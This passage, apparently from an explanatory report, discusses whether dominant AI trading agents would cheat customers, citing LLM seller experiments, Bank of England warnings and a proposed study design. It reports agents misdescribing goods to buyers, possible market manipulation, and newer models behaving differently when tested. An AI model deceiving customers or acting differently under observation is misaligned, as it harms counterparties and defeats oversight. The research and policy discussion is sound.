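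These results don't show that the sellers ignored the future. Everyone knew that the 16th round was the last, and game theory predicts that purely selfish sellers will cheat from the start in that case. The customers also gave the sellers little reason to behave better, because they didn't punish cheating. The sellers weren't too big to punish, since each customer was a quarter of the market and could easily have taken its business elsewhere. Reputation helped less consistently than in similar experiments with people.

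The sellers' instructions made much more difference. Sellers told to care only about fairness rarely did a minor repair on a big problem. Those told to maximise the joint payoff earned their customers $405, but set their prices so low that they lost $60 themselves, a loss no real business could keep up.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a remedy for dishonest sellers. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o traded in a simulated online shop. Sellers chose the quality of their goods and the quality they advertised, and buyers found out the truth only after paying. Buyers' ratings became public after a delay. With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed their goods. Deception fell when sellers could also post a warrant, which is a deposit that goes to the buyer, less a fee, if the buyer shows that the advertisement was false. Warrants still reduced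 deception when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure.

Suppose a seller saves $4 by passing off poor goods as good ones, and half the buyers who receive them make a claim. A deposit of more than $8 then makes lying unprofitable. This threshold does not depend on δ, so a warrant can restrain even a seller that places no value on the future. The warrant also works without a boycott, because each buyer has its own reason to claim.

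But buyers must be able to tell that they were cheated, and on an anonymous exchange they usually can't. Sellers in the simulation could also choose not to post a warrant, and a dominant trader whose customers had nowhere else to go might do the same. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both studies, and they might be better at both punishing and cheating.

### What officials have warned about

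Bank of England officials have worried about the goals of trading programs for several years. Hall pointed out in 2024 that each trader tries to maximise its return, while the public needs a stable and efficient market. He thought that programs which profit from other people's buying and selling could learn to amplify shocks. He also noted that when developers adjust a program through human feedback, nobody knows the resulting reward function. An owner might then be unable to tell how much weight the program gave to keeping its customers. Hall thought that firms need limits on what their programs can do and a way to switch them off, and that managers remain responsible for the results.

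In 2025 the Bank of England warned that models might learn to profit from periods of stress. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI did not yet threaten the financial system as a whole, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). In April 2026 the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* said that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

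In June 2026 Breeden warned that agents that respond the same way to the same events could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public want. She asked whether developers could build public policy aims into those objectives, and whether markets need switches to halt trading if faulty models caused a collapse. According to Jakubowski, Hall warned in November that agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity.

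These are warnings about what could happen, and most concern many agents acting alike. The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment, as Business Quarter describes it, also looked at agents in different institutions that react to similar information. A single program making 40% of all trades would create the same danger more directly, because all those trades would follow one set of rules.

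Erlei and Meub's experiment gives some support to Breeden's suggestion about objectives, since instructions affected honesty far more than reputation did. But a dominant trader's owner would have to choose such an objective and accept the lost profit, or a regulator would have to require it.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has one very large trader dealing with many small counterparties that can learn and leave. The informed traders in Dou and colleagues' experiments are rivals of similar standing. Foscari and colleagues study one trader on each side, and Tsaknaki and colleagues study one trader facing a formula. The language-model studies include customers who can go elsewhere, but no seller in them is dominant by design.

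A suitable experiment would train one trader alongside, say, a thousand small counterparties. The large trader could fill orders fairly, worsen prices slightly or push the market before customers had to buy. Customers could stay, send smaller orders or move to a rival dealer. The researchers would then vary four things separately:

- the large trader's share of the market, perhaps from 5% to 60%
- its δ and the length of its training episodes
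- whether customers see only their own trades, a shared record of the trader's conduct, or nothing that identifies it
- the size and likelihood of a fine

The three views make different predictions. If a large stake in the market restrains the trader, it should do less damage per dollar gained as its share grows, even when nobody can identify it and no fine applies. If size makes punishment less effective, a shared record should restrain a trader with 5% of the market much more than one with 60%. If the law is the main restraint, fines should change the trader's behaviour far more than δ or the record does.

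The researchers would also need a version in which customers can never leave. If the trader manipulates just as often when customers can't leave, the risk of losing them is not restraining it. Another version should replace the large trader with several smaller ones that have the same combined share, to separate the effects of size from those of collusion.

Experiments with language-model agents would need one more precaution, because an agent might deal honestly only because it recognised the experiment. Goldstein argues that simulation results carry over well to real markets because AI agents do not distinguish between the two. That is true of a Q-learning program, which has only a table of estimates, but Breeden cites evidence that some newer models behave differently when tested.

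Breeden says the Bank is already working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations of herding among AI agents, which researchers might be able to adapt. The customers would be the hardest part to get right. If researchers programmed every customer to leave after one bad trade, they would be assuming that a boycott happens, which is the point in dispute. The customers would have to learn when leaving was worthwhile.
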